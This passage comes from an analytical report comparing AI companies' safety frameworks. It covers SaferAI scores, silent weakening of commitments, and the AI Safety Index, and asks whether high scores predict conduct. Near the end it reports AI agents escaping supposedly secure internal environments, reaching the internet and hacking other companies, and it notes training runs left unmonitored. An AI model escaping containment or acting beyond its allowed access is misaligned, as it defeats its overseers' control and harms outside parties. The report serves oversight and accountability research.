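| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

On risk identification, most companies track two to four familiar dangers. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on committing to look for unfamiliar ones, and the other three scored at most 10%. Risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerances, key risk indicators and key control indicators, is the weakest dimension. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

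The scores for risk treatment vary with the type of safeguard. Amazon scored 74% on security because it described its measures in detail, including the encryption standards. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Governance scores vary the most between companies, because a few have written down roles and checks that most others do not mention.

To score well on one of SaferAI's criteria, a company has to state, in words or numbers, the most risk it will accept for every type of risk it covers. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining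 either term, and declines to set any acceptance criteria for misaligned models. Meta still lacks a usable tolerance because it never states what likelihood it would accept for the outcomes it lists. SaferAI scores stated likelihoods under a separate criterion, on which no company got more than 10%.

The bottom row of the table describes an imaginary company that copies the best promise any of the twelve has made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the best promises come from companies that do not build the most capable models. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. These companies may find it easier to make strong promises because they face less pressure to act on them. SaferAI discloses that it helped to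 write G42's framework, which came third.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI acknowledges that a company with careful practices and a vague framework will score badly. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI has since agreed not to remove a finding from Apollo Research's report just because it is unfavourable, which is better than its score suggests. Scores can also be too high, because SaferAI checks whether a promise exists, not how good it is. A company can score well for setting a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

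Graders can also reasonably disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, one such disagreement would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Two or three could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, but bringing Google DeepMind level with Anthropic would take about 36, all in the same direction. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less secure. SaferAI gives each dimension a quarter of the total, and without the governance dimension OpenAI would beat Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

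The benchmark is more open to question than the arithmetic. SaferAI took its criteria from the 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study. A company that managed risk well in some other way would lose marks. SaferAI calls the benchmark aspirational and argues that the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as nuclear power or aviation. That is a fair reason to use it, but the 34% score then measures how closely Anthropic matches SaferAI's ideal, not how much risk Anthropic has removed.

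Scores also go out of date. The 34% belongs to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Revisions that companies do not announce

SaferAI noticed some companies weakening their commitments between versions. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute sought to measure how often this happens and whether the companies disclose it. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the same twelve companies' frameworks, along with anything the companies had published about their changes. He then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies.

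Zhu counts a change as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. His "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account. Suppose a company used to promise tests every three months and now promises them every six:

| The company's account of the revision | Zhu's label | Counts as silent under the strict measure? | Under the lenient measure? |
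|---|---|---|---|
| "We now test every six months instead of every three" | Announced | No | No |
| "We have revised our testing schedule" | Partially announced | Yes | No |
| Nothing about testing | Silent | Yes | Yes |

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10:

strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 57%

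lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 24%

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. These eight contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. The other four revisions are all from xAI, which explained none of them. Zhu gives xAI no rate, so the average excludes the company that disclosed least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

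Companies also loosened existing commitments far more often than they tightened them. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, which this figure leaves out. If those count as improvements, the loosening changes make up 48% of all material changes. Both percentages weight every change equally, so a new promise to publish a summary counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

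Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind set its threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration ("e.g. 2x") over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since whoever writes the announcements may be keener to describe additions.

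Longer explanations did not clearly help, but itemised ones seemed to. Eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most reliable account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which were missing from the company's written summaries. Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California and the European Code of Practice already require an explanation of changes, but a general one is enough to comply.

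### Claude as coder

Zhu's results depend on thousands of small judgements, most of them first made by a Claude model, which labelled all 710 commitments using rules Zhu had written. Zhu reviewed 244 of the commitments individually, spot-checked 45 of the rest, and later re-examined 249 whose labels differed between repeat runs. No other person labelled any of them independently, and Zhu had a hypothesis to test.

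To check the labels, he had the same model repeat the work three times, then gave a sample of 50 commitments to two other Claude models. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of such agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Against the final labels, the two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it, partially announced it or left it out. Krippendorff considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

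Nearly all of that disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced", which affects only the strict rate. The models and the final labels agreed 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to the change at all. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore safer to quote than the strict rate of 64%, which depends more on how much detail a reader expects from an announcement.

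Agreement among Claude models is also weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training, because the models may make the same mistakes, just as two monitors built from one base model may miss the same attack. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, as its biggest revision has a strict rate of 67%, slightly above the average. Zhu has released the texts, labels and instructions, so a few independent human coders could settle most of these doubts.

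### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms, whistleblowing and preparation for extreme risks. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

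For safety frameworks, the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but gave its own grades, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Five companies appear in both:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

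The rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI attributes a similar difference in an earlier edition to its own focus on explicit commitments. Meta makes more of these than Google DeepMind, while other assessments also credit safety research and published test results. The timing of the assessments also matters, because both companies revised their frameworks before the 2026 index came out.

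The index also grades companies that have published no safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, got a D− for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got an F.

A panel can consider evidence that does not fit a checklist, such as lawsuits over users' deaths. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result with different weights, as they can with SaferAI's. Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could oppose that call and still manage its models carefully.

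The panel's most serious complaint is about promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned theirs, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

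### Missing science, poor fit and neglect

A low score may mean that a company has neglected something other industries have done for decades, or that nobody knows how to do it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sort the field's unsolved problems by cause. In some cases researchers have not reached a scientific or technical consensus. In others, established risk management does not suit frontier AI, or organisations have failed to apply what they already know. SaferAI's results seem to include gaps of each kind:

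| Cause | Problem described by Ziosi and colleagues | Gap in the frameworks that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing science | Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how well they work | Median of 6% for measures against loss of control |
| Poor fit with established methods | Limits on acceptable risk refer to a model's abilities, not to the likelihood and severity of harm | No company states its tolerance as a probability and a severity |
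| Failure to implement | Companies study what a model can do more than the tools and access people give it | Seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit |

The internal audit example rests on SaferAI's interpretation, because Ziosi and colleagues leave governance out of their review. SaferAI points out that banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors, and that the best governance promises from AI companies, taken together, would score 75%. Most of the other companies could adopt those promises right away. On risk analysis and evaluation, adopting the best promises would bring a company only to 39%, so closing part of the remaining gap probably requires new methods.

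Ziosi and colleagues list 15 open problems in planning and in identifying risks. They attribute eight to poor fit, six to failures of implementation and only one to a lack of scientific consensus. These counts do not describe the whole field, because they do not claim that the list is complete, and researchers may know too little about some areas even to state the problems.

Poor fit also only partly excuses AI companies that do not state their risk limits. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI company cannot estimate its risk nearly as well as a reactor operator can, but it could still state what level of risk it considers unacceptable.

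One of the implementation failures could let risk grow without any company breaking a rule. Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Suppose two rivals take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the other's latest model. After ten releases, the newest model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline (1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.6). Ziosi and colleagues mention the "boiling frog" when discussing this problem.

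### The case for flexible documents

Companies can reply that they need to be able to revise their frameworks because the field is young. A fixed test goes out of date as models improve. A precise commitment can turn out to be wrong, and in California breaking it may lead to a fine. Critics accept much of this. Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be inadequate and give credit for regular revision. SaferAI grants that vague wording may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards will work.

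This is a good defence where the science is missing. A company that does not know how to contain a misaligned model cannot specify the method in advance, but it can name the person who will decide whether a proposed method is good enough. The defence is much weaker for internal audit, which does not depend on any discovery about AI.

Companies can keep their frameworks flexible and still tell readers what has changed. The third version of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, shows how easily a careful reader can miss changes. SaferAI praised the revision as more transparent because Anthropic explained at length why it made the main change, which was to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Zhu found that the same explanation did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic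 has published redlines for five other revisions, so it could have published one for this revision too.

### Whether high scores predict safer conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, but both have had serious containment failures. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents from both companies had escaped supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into other companies.

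The scores may still be useful, but low scorers are not necessarily safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable models, so they have more to contain, and they may also be better at noticing when something goes wrong. If one company has ten incidents and reports eight, while another has twenty but detects and reports only one, the first would look eight times worse in the public record despite having half as many incidents.

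SaferAI's highest scores for promising to pause development were a poor guide to what companies would do once a pause became a real possibility. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score, 50%, for committing to stop if their safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise. OpenAI paused only part of its work when Astra reached the Critical threshold, and the index's reviewers say that Meta has backslid too. xAI had said only that it "may" shut a system down.

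Testing whether companies' scores predict their conduct would be hard. With twelve companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance, and nobody has a comparable measure of conduct for all twelve. A more practical test would have outside assessors check one promise, such as monitoring agents during training, at every company. METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI and found unmonitored reinforcement learning runs that readers could not have learned about from the framework.
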